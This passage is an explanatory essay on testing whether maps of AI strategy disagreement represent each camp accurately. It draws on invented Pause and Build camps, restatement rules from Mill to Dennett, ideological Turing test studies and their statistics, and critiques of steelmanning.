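# Checking maps of AI strategy disagreement by asking each camp whether it recognises its own position

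## What is a crux map, and what does it mean for a camp to endorse its place on one?

A crux map is a published account of a disagreement that lists the beliefs people disagree about and records where each side stands on them. Writers on artificial intelligence make these maps because well-informed people recommend very different approaches to the most capable AI systems, and newcomers cannot easily see why from the recommendations alone. If a map's author attributes beliefs to a side that it does not hold, or misstates its reasons for the beliefs it does hold, readers will misunderstand the disagreement.

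Four broad recommendations account for most of the dispute. Some people want governments and companies to halt or pause the training of more capable systems, usually until some safety condition is met. Others would keep building cautiously, with tests before each release and outside checks on the results. Those who favour a race think the greater danger is that a rival, often another country, will build powerful AI first. And some people expect AI to spread slowly through the economy, as electricity did, so they would treat it as an ordinary technology and regulate its uses one by one. Mapmakers usually trace these differences to beliefs about timelines (how soon AI will match people at most intellectual work), alignment (how hard it is to make a system reliably pursue what its developers intend) and cooperation (whether rival companies and states could agree to hold back and keep to the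 agreement). No single belief determines a recommendation. Someone who expects very powerful AI within a few years may, for that reason, favour either a halt or a race.

A camp is a group of people who share a broad recommendation about AI, though not always the same reasons for it. *Crux*, a LessWrong entry by Bensinger, Raemon and gjm, defines a crux for a belief B as another belief C such that a person who changed their mind about C would also change it a lot about B. Their example is "it's raining", whose cruxes include being outdoors and feeling the water, and not being in a dream. In AI strategy, B is a recommendation, so a crux is a belief that would change what a person recommends if they changed their mind about it. This is a matter of degree, since changing a belief can lower someone's confidence in a halt from 90% to 60%, or to 10%. Much of what people believe about AI, and will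 argue about at length, is not a crux for them.

Some people state their own cruxes. The Unjournal's *Forum Post Cruxes and Pivotal Questions Explorer* is a searchable table of about 39 posts from two online forums, dated April 2024 to April 2026. The organisation's staff searched the posts for explicit cruxes, statements of what would change the author's mind and similar signals. A mapmaker takes a greater risk by stating other people's cruxes for them, and for a whole camp at once. The mapmaker's account of a camp's beliefs and reasons is a representation of that camp, and a member endorses it by saying that it is accurate.

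### A small map and five ways to get it wrong

Possible errors are easier to see in an example with two invented camps, Pause and Build, because there is no doubt about what their members think.

| | Pause | Build |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | Stop training systems more capable than today's until developers can pass an agreed safety test | Let careful developers keep building, with outside testing |
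| Timelines: will AI that can do nearly all office and research work exist within ten years? | 40% likely | 70% likely |
| Alignment: can developers make such a system reliably do what they intend? | Not by any method now in sight | About even odds, if careful people do the work |
| Cooperation: would rivals keep an agreement to halt? | Probably, with inspections | Almost certainly not |

The two camps give the rows different weight. If Build members came to think that rivals would keep an agreement, they would support a halt. Learning that alignment is harder than they thought would not change their position, because they believe someone less careful would build the system anyway if they stopped. Pause members care most about alignment, and a working alignment method would persuade them to let building resume.

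The simplest mistake a mapmaker can make is to get a camp's position wrong, for example by writing that Pause wants to end all AI research permanently. A reader judging the camp would then look up what hospitals and weather services would lose without AI, and find that they would lose a lot. But Pause members would keep all of those uses, because they object only to training systems more capable than today's. The reader never gets to the awkward question for Pause, which is whether anybody could write the safety test that would lift the halt.

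Getting a camp's position right but its reason wrong does subtler damage. Suppose the author correctly reports that Build wants to keep building, but wrongly attributes this to a belief that alignment is easy. The reader then collects experiments in which AI systems disobey their instructions, expecting that enough of them will win Build over. They would not, but evidence about treaties might, such as how often states have cheated on arms agreements or whether inspectors can find a hidden data centre.

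Something close to this error drew a complaint in 2023. In *AI Risks*, Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2023) sorted the people arguing about AI into doomsayers, reformers and warriors. They wrote that the doomsayers focus on the far-off future, some of them under the influence of longtermism, a philosophy that gives great weight to the distant consequences of present actions. The first reader to comment on Schneier's blog, under the name Medo, disputed only the reason given for the alarm. Medo wrote that many people now expected human-level AI within ten years and that, at least for Medo, this forecast made the matter urgent. Anyone who relied on the essay would argue with Medo about the ethics of future generations instead of the forecast. One commenter cannot speak for a camp, and Schneier and Sanders attributed longtermism only to some of the doomsayers, but they described the doomsayers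 in general as focused on the far-off future.

A map can also give the right belief at the wrong confidence. Pause members put the chance of very capable AI within ten years at 40% and think that is enough to justify a halt. Suppose the map's author reports their estimate as 95%. If no such system appears in that time, a reader will believe the camp gave that outcome only a 5% chance, and will consider its judgement badly discredited. The members actually gave it 60%, so they have little to explain. The misstatement also hides the contentious part of their view, which is how large a risk has to be to justify a halt.

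Leaving out a central reason is harder for an outsider to spot, because every entry on the map may be correct. Suppose the Build members also believe that enforcing a halt would take an authority with the power to inspect every large computing site in the world, and that such an authority would itself be dangerous. The map has no row for this belief, so a reader concludes that distrust of rivals is the only obstacle and looks for evidence that inspections can work. But evidence of more thorough inspection would make these members worry more about the authority. Any author who fixes the list of cruxes before consulting the camps risks this omission.

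The last error is a composite that no member holds. So far each camp has been of one mind, which real camps seldom are. Let Pause have thirty members in three groups of ten, who all want a halt:

- Ten think that powerful AI is near and alignment is very hard, but that rivals would cheat. They want their own country to stop regardless, since they see no prize in being first to build something uncontrollable.
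- Ten think that it is near and that rivals would keep an agreement, but that alignment is manageable given the extra years a halt would buy.
- Ten think that alignment is very hard and that rivals would keep an agreement, but that powerful AI is decades off. They want a halt now, while the industry is still small enough to regulate.

Twenty of the thirty believe that powerful AI is near, twenty that alignment is very hard, and twenty that rivals would cooperate, but none of them believes all three. An author who records the majority answer in each row therefore describes a position that nobody in the camp holds. The reader will suppose that disproving any one row would shake the whole camp, although ten members never relied on that row. Even a survey that every member answered would not prevent this if the author tallied each question separately and never looked at each person's answers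 together.

### Accuracy, endorsement and truth

Readers of a map easily confuse three questions: whether a description is accurate, whether the camp endorses it, and whether the view it describes is true or well argued. For example, the map lists Build as expecting rivals to break an agreement. Checking that entry's accuracy requires finding out what Build members think and why, while checking whether they endorse it requires showing them the entry. Asking them can't settle whether rivals would in fact break the agreement, which is a question for people who study treaties and inspections.

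A camp's endorsement is evidence that its position has been described accurately, but not proof. An author might correctly record that many Build members became surer, after taking jobs at AI companies, that rivals would cheat, and the members might refuse to endorse that description. They might also approve a version that makes them sound more consistent than they are.

Three checks on a map test different things, and a view can pass all of them and still be false. In an ideological Turing test, someone writes as though they held the opposing view, and judges try to tell the text from a real believer's. This tests how accurately the writer can state that view. Review by the people described collects their endorsements and, where they object, their corrections. Steelmanning, which means strengthening an argument before answering it, concerns how well someone could argue the view, and people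 dispute whether the strengthened version still belongs to its original holders.

### The restatement rule, from Mill to Dennett

The demand that critics understand an opponent from the inside is much older than disputes about AI. John Stuart Mill wrote in *On Liberty* (1859) that "he who knows only his own side of the case, knows little of that." He made an exception for geometry, where all the argument is on one side, so a student can learn the proofs and ignore objectors. In morals, politics and religion, he thought, the truth depends on a balance between conflicting reasons, so someone who does not know the opposing reasons has no ground for preferring either opinion.

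Mill then added that students must hear opposing arguments in their most persuasive form from "persons who actually believe them", and not only from their own teachers, who present the arguments in their own way and supply refutations along with them. A crux map by a member of one camp puts its readers in the same position as students who hear the arguments only from their teachers. But Mill offered no way of finding out whether a student had understood the arguments. In his account, opponents supply arguments but never judge the student's version of them. Where no real opponents exist, he would have people invent some and give them the best arguments a devil's advocate could devise, but an invented opponent cannot check whether the student has understood.

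The psychologist Carl Rogers let the opponent decide whether their view had been restated correctly. In a 1951 talk at Northwestern University, which The Marginalian's *How to Fix Breakdowns in Communication* (2025) describes, he traced misunderstanding to the habit of judging what other people say before grasping it. He proposed an experiment for the next argument at home or among friends, in which nobody may speak for themselves until they have restated the previous speaker's ideas and feelings "accurately, and to that speaker's satisfaction", in the older wording that the Center for Building a Culture of Empathy quotes. This rule requires both accuracy and the speaker's endorsement. In a live conversation Rogers could more or less treat the two as one, because a dissatisfied speaker says so at once and the other person tries again.

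He also made clear that one side can restate the other's view to its satisfaction without agreeing with it. In the version that the *Harvard Business Review* published in 1952 and reprinted as part of Rogers and Roethlisberger's *Barriers and Gateways to Communication* (1991), he imagined a labour dispute in which union and management each state the other's case in a way the other accepts, without conceding anything. He then imagined something very like a crux map reviewed by the people on it. A neutral international group would visit two countries in conflict, summarise each one's views, and revise each summary until that country agreed that it described the situation as the country saw it. The group would then distribute both summaries widely.

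Rogers reported no trial of this. His experience came from therapy and small face-to-face groups, and he admitted that psychotherapists did not know the answer for large groups or for people speaking as representatives of others. He still expected a lot from mutual understanding, and thought it would "almost surely" lead to a reasonable settlement of the labour dispute. In a commentary printed with the 1991 version, John Gabarro of Harvard Business School thought this far too optimistic, since understanding can improve a negotiation but cannot resolve a conflict by itself. The same is true of Pause and Build, who would still disagree about whether rivals cheat even if each could state the other's case perfectly.

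Anatol Rapoport, a game theorist who worked on conflict during the Cold War, brought Rogers's restatement rule from therapy into debate. Rapoport's *Three Modes of Conflict* (1961) distinguishes fights, games and debates. In a fight, the opponent is only a noxious thing to destroy or drive away. In a game one tries to outwit the opponent, and in a debate to convince them. Rapoport credited Rogers for the restatement rule and added two demands. A debater should work out the conditions under which the opponent's position would be justified (even "black is white" is true of a photographic negative), and should assume that the opponent is like them in both faults and merits.

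Rapoport's own practice drew an immediate complaint from an author whose paper he had commented on in the same journal issue. *Remarks on Anatol Rapoport's Paper* (1961) accepted the principles wherever their assumptions apply, but pointed to a "wide discrepancy" between them and Rapoport's comments. The complaint does not establish that Rapoport had misdescribed the paper, but it does show that the rule's best-known champion could sincerely believe in it and still leave the other party dissatisfied, which is a reason to ask the other party whether the description is right.

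Most people now know the rule through the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Slee (2007) quoted his version in a tribute to Rapoport in February of that year, and it also appears in Dennett's book *Intuition Pumps and Other Tools for Thinking* (2013). The RationalWiki page *Rapoport's Rules* reproduces the passage from the book. A critic should first restate the target's position so clearly, vividly and fairly that the target says, "Thanks, I wish I'd thought of putting it that way." The critic should then list points of agreement and mention anything learned from the target before starting to criticise. Dennett said in a footnote that the wording was his own, from memory of a correspondence with Rapoport that now seems to be lost.

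Dennett's wording sets a higher standard than Rogers's, because the speaker must prefer the critic's phrasing to their own, not just be satisfied with it. An accurate summary of a muddled argument would pass Rogers's test but probably fail Dennett's, so a critic who follows Dennett has some incentive to tidy the argument up.

Dennett's own example falls between the two. He sent a draft chapter of *Freedom Evolves* (2003) to Robert Kane, a philosopher whose account of free will he rejected. Kane replied that he liked it despite their differences and found the treatment of his view "extensive and generally fair". He endorsed the description, with a small reservation, without agreeing with Dennett. Others whose views Dennett treated with the same care responded less warmly, and he suspected that fair criticism is sometimes harder to bear. If he was right, a camp may refuse to endorse a description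 because it is wrong or because it is uncomfortably accurate, so an author has to ask what exactly the members object to.

Muehlhauser (2016), in *Rapoport's First Rule and Efficient Reading*, observed that critics in science and philosophy almost never follow the first rule, and that in many cases doing so may not be worth the effort. He still valued the exceptions because he spent a lot of time forming quick first impressions of unfamiliar debates. Most readers of a crux map are in the same situation, and cannot tell from the map alone whether the camps would recognise their own positions.

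## How does an ideological Turing test work, and how well do people pass it?

Rogers let a single opponent decide whether a restatement was right. In an ideological Turing test, many members of the opposing side judge the texts without knowing which ones impostors wrote, so the result is a number that outsiders can check.

The economist Bryan Caplan proposed the test on Econlib (2011) and named it after Alan Turing's test of whether a judge can tell a machine from a person in conversation. He was responding to another economist, Paul Krugman, who had told an interviewer that liberals can explain what conservatives think because they listen. Krugman said that fierce opponents of Keynesian economics, which favours government spending to end a slump, cannot even explain what a Keynesian argument is. Caplan, a libertarian, believed the reverse. He wrote that nobody gets a doctorate from a leading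 economics department without learning some Keynesian arguments, but that it is easy to get one without learning what libertarians think.

Caplan proposed a contest to settle the question. He would join five liberal social scientists in a chat room, where liberal readers would question all six for an hour and then vote on who was not really a liberal. Krugman would do the same among five libertarians, with libertarian readers judging. Caplan offered to bet that he would fool more voters than Krugman. Krugman did not accept, as the blogger Leah Libresco recalls in *Imitation is the Sincerest Form of Argument*.

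A reader called Ben soon pointed out that Caplan's post launching the test had left out the start of Krugman's statement, "In my experience with these things". The omission didn't change the belief Krugman was expressing, but it made him sound slightly more confident than he intended.

Caplan also thought the test had some bearing on who was right. He argued that if people can explain a position correctly and still reject it, the position is less likely to be true. But if Pause and Build members could imitate each other perfectly, this argument would count equally against both camps. How well people can explain a view also depends partly on what they had to study, which is why Caplan expected to win.

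Ilya Somin, a libertarian law professor, tried writing as a liberal on his group blog, The Volokh Conspiracy. In *Assessing My Ideological Turing Test* (2011), he reported that more readers thought he had failed than succeeded. He thought this was partly because they already knew he was a libertarian and were on their guard, and partly because he had used little aggressive rhetoric. The physicist Sean Carroll thought the attempt was decent, but in Preposterous Universe's *The Atheism/Religion Turing Test* he repeated a third weakness that Somin had admitted, that his liberal sometimes seemed more concerned with disputing libertarianism than with making a positive case. The first problem disappears if the judges don't know who is writing, and the second is a matter of tone. The third is a matter of substance, because Somin had his liberal answer the arguments that a libertarian would think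 need answering.

### The procedure, step by step

A test that avoids Somin's first problem might run as follows, with members of Pause writing as members of Build.

1. The organisers put the same question to both camps, such as why companies should go on building more capable AI, with the same word limit. Build members answer sincerely. Pause members answer as if they belonged to Build, and earn a bonus if they convince people.
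2. The organisers remove the names and shuffle the answers together.
3. Other Build members act as judges. They know that some of the texts are fake, but not which ones, and they earn a bonus for each correct verdict.
4. Each judge marks each text as real or fake. The organisers compare how often the judges accepted impostors' texts with how often they accepted sincere ones.

The judges should belong to the camp that the impostors are imitating, because a judge who shares the writer's caricature of that camp will mistake it for the camp's actual position. One commenter on Caplan's post suspected that a liberal posing as a conservative would find it much easier to fool other liberals than to fool conservatives.

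### Why a score needs a believer baseline

Judges also make mistakes about their own side. The share of sincere texts they accept is the believer baseline, and an impostor's score means little without it. Suppose judges accept 60% of the impostors' texts. If they accept 90% of the sincere texts, the impostors are doing badly. If they also accept 60% of the sincere texts, they cannot tell the two groups apart. If they accept only 50% of the sincere texts, they find the impostors more convincing than real Build members. This can happen because real people have odd reasons and explain them untidily, while an impostor tends to write what a typical member ought to say.

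Now suppose that judges accept 70% of the texts by real Build members and 60% of those by impostors, a shortfall of 10 percentage points. A judge who sees equal numbers of each gets 55% of verdicts right (70% on the sincere texts and 40% on the fakes), when guessing would give 50%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a shortfall this small at the usual 5% significance level, the organisers need about 356 judgements on each kind of text. The standard formula for comparing two proportions gives

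n = (1.96 × √(2 × 0.65 × 0.35) + 0.84 × √(0.7 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.4))² ÷ 0.1² ≈ 356

Here 0.65 is the average of the two acceptance rates, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level and 0.84 to the 80% chance of detecting the shortfall. Detecting a shortfall of 5 points instead of 10 would take nearly 1,400 judgements on each kind of text. With only 50 on each, the organisers would miss a 10-point shortfall more than four times in five, and might announce that the impostors had passed.

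The formula also holds only if the judgements are independent, which they are not if several people judge the same text. Suppose ten judges read each text and their verdicts on it have a modest correlation of 0.1. The organisers then need 1.9 times as many judgements, or about 676 of each kind, spread over about 68 texts. Collecting 356 verdicts on a single impostor's essay would give a good estimate of how convincing that essay is, but very little evidence of how well Pause members in general understand Build.

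### What happened when people tried it

Libresco, then an atheist, ran the test on religion. According to The Volokh Conspiracy, fifteen participants in the first contest, in 2011, answered four questions as atheists and then four as Christians, and readers voted on which answers were genuine. Some participants were atheists and the rest were Christians, so everyone answered sincerely in one round and pretended in the other. The votes on the sincere answers in each round therefore provide a baseline for judging the imitations.

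Fifteen volunteers are too few to show whether atheists or Christians understand the other side better, and the voters were self-selected readers. Libresco (2012) later told her readers she was disappointed in them for not complaining when she showed them the winners and losers. The 2013 Christian round on her blog, Unequally Yoked (2013), had only twelve entries.

These contests are more useful for showing how people judge the answers. Caplan voted in the 2011 atheist round and explained his reasoning on Econlib (2011). He found the answers amazingly credible and was never more than 80% sure of a verdict. He took mentions of obscure atheist authors as a sign of a real atheist. He suspected that writers who dwelt on the problem of evil (why a good God would allow suffering) were Christians, because he thought the argument probably weighed heavily on Christians and had rarely heard atheists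 make much of it.

An impostor could get past the first of these cues with an hour's reading. The second is closer to what a crux map needs. If Caplan's hunch was right, the impostor used a real atheist argument but gave it the weight it has for a Christian. Mapmakers make the same mistake when they correctly identify a camp's belief but wrongly list it as the reason for the camp's recommendation.

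In a much larger study, neither Democrats nor Republicans could tell real members of their own party from impostors. Adam Mastroianni reported the results in Experimental History's *Both Democrats and Republicans can pass the Ideological Turing Test*. Surveys suggest that American partisans hold mistaken ideas about each other, and Mastroianni, Jason Dana and Kris Nichols wanted to see whether they could still imitate each other. In 2019 they recruited 902 Democrats and Republicans online and randomly assigned each to write at least 100 words beginning either "I'm a Democrat because" or "I'm a Republican because", so about half of the writers were lying. Writers earned a bonus if they convinced a majority of readers. Another 746 partisans then judged sixteen texts each, with a bonus for accuracy.

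The sample was large enough that a 10-point shortfall would probably have shown up. If every reader finished, they made almost 12,000 judgements, about half of them on texts from their own side. Readers judged texts to be real too often, and those who felt confident were no more accurate. Strong partisans imitated the other party as well as moderates did. Writers' predictions of how well they had done did not correlate with their scores, so a mapmaker who feels sure of having understood the other side may understand it no better than one who feels unsure.

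Two further results make it harder to treat the pass as proof of mutual understanding. Readers were no better at spotting fakes of their own party than fakes of the other one, although they should know more about their own side, perhaps because the texts contained little that only an insider would know. And a statistical model that Nichols trained on the texts classified about 70% of them correctly. With equal numbers of real and fake texts, this means the model's acceptance rate was 40 percentage points higher for real texts than for fakes, while human readers accepted both at almost the same rate. The fakes therefore differed from the real texts in ways that people missed, but the model's success does not show whether those differences were in the reasons or only in the style.

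In *The Ideological Turing Test*, Brand, Brady and Stafford (2025) asked judges how much they agreed with the reasons people gave, instead of having them guess. They recruited 600 people, 100 on each side of three British disputes: veganism, Covid vaccination and Brexit. Each person gave three reasons that someone on their own side might give and three that an opponent might give. Another 1,200 people rated their agreement with the reasons on a seven-point scale, without knowing which side had written them. Each reason got ten ratings from each side.

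The researchers first put every reason into the first person and removed the insults. One writer had called vaccine opponents "idiots" who think they will become magnetic, and this became "I think I will become magnetic". The figures below show how the people being imitated rated the impostors' reasons and their own side's, and the shortfall is the difference between the two. A reason passed the fixed standard if it got a rating of "agree" or "strongly agree", and the relative standard if it matched the average rating for the believers' own reasons, rounded to the nearest whole point.

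| Who wrote, and as whom | Impostors' reasons | Believers' own reasons | Shortfall | Pass rate, fixed standard | Pass rate, relative standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vegans as non-vegans | 4.46 | 4.49 | 0.03 | 32% | 71% |
| Non-vegans as vegans | 5.81 | 6.00 | 0.19 | 71% | 71% |
| Brexit Leavers as Remainers | 4.88 | 5.12 | 0.24 | 46% | 64% |
| Brexit Remainers as Leavers | 4.97 | 5.23 | 0.26 | 44% | 66% |
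| Vaccine supporters as opponents | 5.00 | 5.57 | 0.57 | 49% | 54% |
| Vaccine opponents as supporters | 5.21 | 5.96 | 0.75 | 54% | 54% |

On the fixed standard, vegans look far worse at understanding non-vegans than the other way round. But non-vegans were lukewarm about everybody's reasons for not being vegan, including those written by other non-vegans. Using their rating of other non-vegans' reasons as the baseline raises the vegans' pass rate from 32% to 71% and removes the difference. The new figure depends heavily on rounding, because the baseline of 4.49 rounds down to 4, "neither agree nor disagree", and if it had been slightly higher, the vegans would have needed a 5. The shortfalls in the table avoid this problem. They show that the impostors came close in all six cases but never quite matched the people they were imitating. The impostors did worst on vaccination, where they fell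 more than half a point short on each side.

People who reported reading more about the dispute, or discussing it more with opponents, were no more likely to pass, and in the veganism group they were less likely to meet the fixed standard. Brand and colleagues also found no sign that minorities have an advantage. A commenter on Caplan's post had suggested they would, since they live surrounded by the majority's opinions. Those who passed thought slightly better of their opponents. On Brexit, 41% of them disagreed that the other side was ignorant, compared with 38% of those who failed.

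But Mastroianni mentions an experiment by Mike Yeomans in which people did a poor job of posing as supporters or opponents of ObamaCare, the American health insurance law. He suggests that the difference from the British results may be due to the issues, or that listing arguments may be easier than writing a whole statement. If the issue matters that much, a pass rate from party politics or veganism may not hold for AI strategy.

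### Slogans, and what might catch them

Someone might pass a 100-word test just by repeating the other side's slogans. Apxhard, a commenter on Experimental History, observed that nobody can tell from the sentence "I am a Republican" whether its author is one, and asked why a paragraph should be very different. Apxhard added that any Democrat can pretend to believe that global warming is a scam, but that Democrats have almost never heard the argument that climate policies will fail because they rest on a misunderstanding of how energy use relates to human flourishing, so few could make it.

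The simplest remedy is to ask for longer texts. Mastroianni thought that impostors might not stay convincing for 1,000 words, but that many sincere people would also struggle to write that much convincingly about their own beliefs. Longer texts could therefore lower both the believer baseline and the impostors' score, so the organisers would have to measure both again.

Apxhard preferred a conversation of about ten minutes, in which judges could ask why the writer believes something and how they respond to contrary evidence. This resembles Caplan's original chat room, and it makes an impostor explain how one belief supports another. Mastroianni was again cautious, because judges may not know what to ask and everybody may start to look suspicious under questioning.

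*The Ideological Turing Test for moderation of issue-based affective animosity* (Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck, 2025) describes an experiment in which impostors had to defend themselves in conversation. In pairs, 153 students at the University of Michigan debated issues such as abortion and mask mandates in an anonymous text chat. Both students in a pair held the same view, but one argued against it. They had 25 minutes to prepare and 25 minutes to debate. Fifty other students instead wrote essays of about 300 words, half of them for the side they rejected. At least three fellow students then read each exchange or pair of essays and judged who was more likely to be pretending and who had argued better.

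The design would suit a test of understanding, but the researchers wanted to know whether arguing the other side makes people less hostile to it. They report that judges found 102 of the 203 students authentic, counting impostors and sincere students together. This figure is not a pass rate, because the judges chose the likelier pretender in each pair, so about half the students would be judged authentic however well the impostors wrote. The students could also use language models while preparing, so a convincing text may not reflect the student's own understanding.

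The exercises may reduce hostility, but the evidence is uncertain. Right after the session, 60% of those who had written an essay for the other side felt warmer towards their opponents, as did 44% of those who had debated for it. About two weeks later the figures were 38% and 52%. Debate may have the more lasting effect, but only thirteen of the essay writers answered the later survey, and the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant. Gamba and colleagues ran the debates in the autumn of 2023 and spring of 2024 and the essays in the autumn of 2024, around a presidential election, so timing could account for some of the difference. Students whom the judges found authentic did not warm to their opponents more than the others did, so warmth and convincing performance need to be measured separately.

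Expert judges are another remedy for slogans. Caplan wanted social scientists with doctorates in the chat room and thought comparisons should be limited to people in the same field. An expert would notice that an argument is out of date or that the camp no longer takes it seriously. But experts may have unusual reasons for their views. A Build member who negotiates treaties for a living might reject a text that most other members would say expresses their view, so expert judges need a baseline from sincere texts by both ordinary members and other experts.

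Another commenter on Mastroianni's post proposed changing the payments so that a Democrat posing as a Republican would earn $10 for each Republican who believed the text and lose $10 for each Democrat who did. Half of the writers would instead try to convince only Democrats. If the parties understood each other perfectly, both tasks would be impossible, because any text that convinced one side would convince the other. Texts that fooled only Democrats would show what Democrats wrongly believe about Republicans. For a crux map, such texts are more useful than a pass rate because they show which errors outsiders share and members of the camp can recognise.

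### What would have to change to test a crux map

None of the experiments described here had anyone write as a member of an AI camp, so their implications for maps of AI strategy can only be inferred. The idea is familiar to people who work on AI safety. *Ideological Turing Tests*, an entry on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, describes passing as a sign that someone understands the opposing ideology "on a deep level". The results from 100-word texts do not support so strong a claim, at least for texts that short.

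Some doubt that the test deserves much attention. *On the Contrary, Steelmanning Is Normal; ITT-Passing Is Niche* argues that people who want to know how the world works should mostly study the world, not other people's models of it. The writer admits being unable to pass as a believer in Islam or extrasensory perception, and doesn't mind, because there isn't time to learn every view one has good reason to reject. The test is still useful for checking that two people are not talking past each other. The argument for studying the world directly seems right for someone trying to predict whether rivals would keep an agreement to halt AI. It has much less force for people mapping the disagreement, whose aim is to tell readers what others believe and why.

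In most tests so far, participants give a position and some reasons for it. A test of a crux map also has to check whether they understand how the reasons connect to the recommendation. Suppose a Pause member wrongly thinks that Build's case rests on alignment being easy. Asked to explain, as a Build member would, why companies should keep building, this person might write that careful developers can manage the risks and that rivals will not stop anyway. A real Build member might write the same, so a judge could not tell them apart. The organisers could separate them by also asking whether the writer would support a halt on learning that alignment is much harder than expected. The Pause member would say yes, while real Build members would say no, because someone less careful would go ahead. A similar question about each row of the map would show whether the mapmaker knows which beliefs are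 cruxes.

In Libresco's description of Caplan's challenge, each side fills out a questionnaire honestly and then fills it out again as the other side would. A map test could use a similar format. The organisers could ask the mapmaker to answer as each camp would, ask several members of each camp to answer for themselves, and compare the answers one by one. They would need no judges for questions about probabilities, because they could see directly if the mapmaker had put 95% where Pause members say 40%.

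Counting agreement, as Brand and colleagues did, would be a mistake here because agreement does not identify a crux. People can accept an argument without acting on it. For example, the study's non-vegan judges agreed slightly more with reasons for being vegan (4.55 on average) than with reasons against it (4.49).

Averaging members' agreement with each statement can also favour a composite view that no member holds. Suppose that the thirty Pause members, in their three groups of ten, rate a text saying that powerful AI is near, alignment is very hard and rivals would cooperate. Twenty members agree with each statement, an average of 67%. Now suppose that a member of the first group writes their real view, which differs only in saying that rivals would cheat. Twenty members agree with each of the first two statements and ten with the third, an average of 56%. Sincere texts from the other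 two groups also score 56%, so the composite would outscore every member's real view. The organisers can avoid this by asking judges whether the whole text could be the view of one person they know in the camp, and by checking its combination of answers against the combinations that members gave.

Tone should affect the judges' votes as little as possible. Somin thought he lost votes for being too mild, but a reader of a map would want a mild and accurate account of liberalism. Someone from neither camp could rewrite all the texts in the same plain style, much as Brand and colleagues removed the insults, without changing the reasons or the links between them. In a small field this also helps to hide who wrote each text, since people who have argued about AI for years may recognise each other's prose.

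A map usually has only one author, or a few, who cannot supply 68 independent texts. Organisers could instead use Caplan's chat room of six to test a single account. They would put the map's description of Build into the first person, mix it with five accounts by real Build members, and ask thirty other members which of the six is the outsider's. If the judges were only guessing, about five would choose the map's account, and ten or more would do so only about 2% of the time. The votes for each sincere account serve as the baseline, because an eccentric member may attract more suspicion than the outsider does. Judges should also mark the sentence that decided them, so that the mapmaker can see what seemed wrong.

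Even then, an account can pass with a central reason missing. Real members rarely list everything they believe, so an omission gives judges no cause for suspicion. The invented map of Build had no row for the danger of an authority with the power to inspect every large computing site. A first-person version of that map could easily fool thirty Build members, because most would assume the writer shared this concern but hadn't mentioned it.

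## Is a strengthened version of a view still that view?

Some mapmakers understand a camp's reasons well enough but improve them anyway. Steelmanning an argument means answering the best form of it one can think of, whether or not its holder ever put it that way. The word is a play on "straw man", a weak version of an argument that a critic sets up because it is easy to refute. Rapoport's rules, in Dennett's wording, also encourage a critic to improve on the original, but they let the original speaker judge the result, whereas steelmanning requires only the critic's own approval.

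People often equate steelmanning with the principle of charity. Skeptic Ink's *Against Steelmanning* (2018) points out that charity applies only where the meaning is in doubt. A charitable reader who cannot tell which of two things someone meant assumes the more reasonable one. Someone who steelmans an argument deliberately changes it, even if its meaning is clear.

Strengthening a view comes easily to anyone who sets arguments out in order. Charity Entrepreneurship's *How to come to better conclusions by playing steelman* describes "steelman solitaire", in which one person uses an outlining program to write the best argument for a view, then the best counter-argument, then the best reply. An author could draft most of a crux map this way without talking to anybody. Strengthening a view also seems fair, because advocates often argue badly and a mapmaker from the opposing camp may feel that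 honesty requires giving them a better argument than the one they made.

### One argument written three ways

Take the main argument of the invented Build camp, whose members want careful developers to keep building. In conversation, a member might say:

> Stopping is a fantasy. The other side will carry on whatever they sign, so we'd just be handing them the lead.

A restatement that the member would accept might read:

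> Rivals would almost certainly break an agreement to halt. If careful developers stopped, less careful ones would build the same system anyway. Careful developers should therefore keep going and let outsiders test their work.

And a mapmaker who thinks that a guess about rivals is a shaky basis for a policy might write this steelman:

> Very capable AI could cure diseases that kill millions of people every year, so each year of delay means more deaths. Careful developers should keep building even if every rival would agree to stop.

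The restatement drops the scorn and adds a step the member left out, about who would build the system instead. Its recommendation still depends on what rivals would do. The steelman's recommendation doesn't, and the mapmaker counts this as an improvement because the argument would still hold if a treaty succeeded. But Build members would support a halt if they thought rivals would keep to it, while anyone who had learned their view from the steelman would predict that they'd refuse.

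The map now needs a row on whether a delay is worth the deaths it would cause, with Pause answering yes and Build answering no. But members of both camps would accept the delay if everybody stopped, so the row records a disagreement they don't have. A reader who takes the row seriously will compare death rates with the pace of drug discovery. Evidence about whether states keep agreements could bring the camps together, but it no longer seems to matter.

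Adding the medical benefits of AI to Build's case gives the camp the wrong reason, even if the intent is kind. This error may be harder to catch than a hostile one, because Build members might like an argument that makes their recommendation look stronger. Some people do argue from the medical benefits, and a map should list them separately from Build.

### Objections to steelmanning

Rob Bensinger's *ITT-passing and civility are good; "charity" is bad; steelmanning is niche* (2022) collects several years of objections to steelmanning. Bensinger works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns of extinction from AI. He considers steelmanning useful for brainstorming but thinks people in an argument should mostly focus on learning about the subject, passing each other's ideological Turing tests and finding cruxes. For him, passing the test means describing someone's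 beliefs and reasoning correctly, and doesn't require imitating their jargon.

He quotes Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, who wrote in 2017 that steelmanned versions of his own arguments "rarely resemble my actual views". Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, objected to the practice in general. He said that steelmanning "usually ends up as weakmanning by comparison", meaning that the supposedly improved argument is weaker than the original. He also thought it was false to pretend that people have a good argument when they don't.

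Yudkowsky did see a use for steelmanning. He thought someone who has only heard quantum mechanics explained by the self-help author Deepak Chopra should try to imagine what a competent physicist might say before dismissing the subject. He would allow a steelman in a conversation with a person one respects only as an open offer. The speaker could say that they reject the other person's reason for a claim but accept the claim for a different reason, and ask whether that is enough to move on. The other person may say no because their later conclusions depend on the exact argument. Build members would have to say no to the steelman about curing diseases, because it supports their recommendation but wrongly commits them to building even under a reliable treaty.

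Bensinger's objection is the most directly relevant to maps. He argues that what someone believes is a question of fact, and that steelmanning tempts people to treat it as a game in which every player deserves a fair share of points. He dislikes the word "charity" even more, because it covers both being friendly and having accurate beliefs about others, and people slide from one to the other. A commenter on his post recalled hearing about an argument-mapping website whose moderators took charity to mean that humans are basically good, and so ruled out arguments about corruption and bad motives. The story is second-hand, and the commenter couldn't remember the site's name. But under such a rule, Build's main argument, that rivals would cheat, might never appear on a map.

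None of this measures how often steelmen misrepresent people. Karnofsky described only his own experience, and someone who argues in public for unusual views may have their arguments clumsily "improved" more often than most people do.

### The case for repairing other people's arguments

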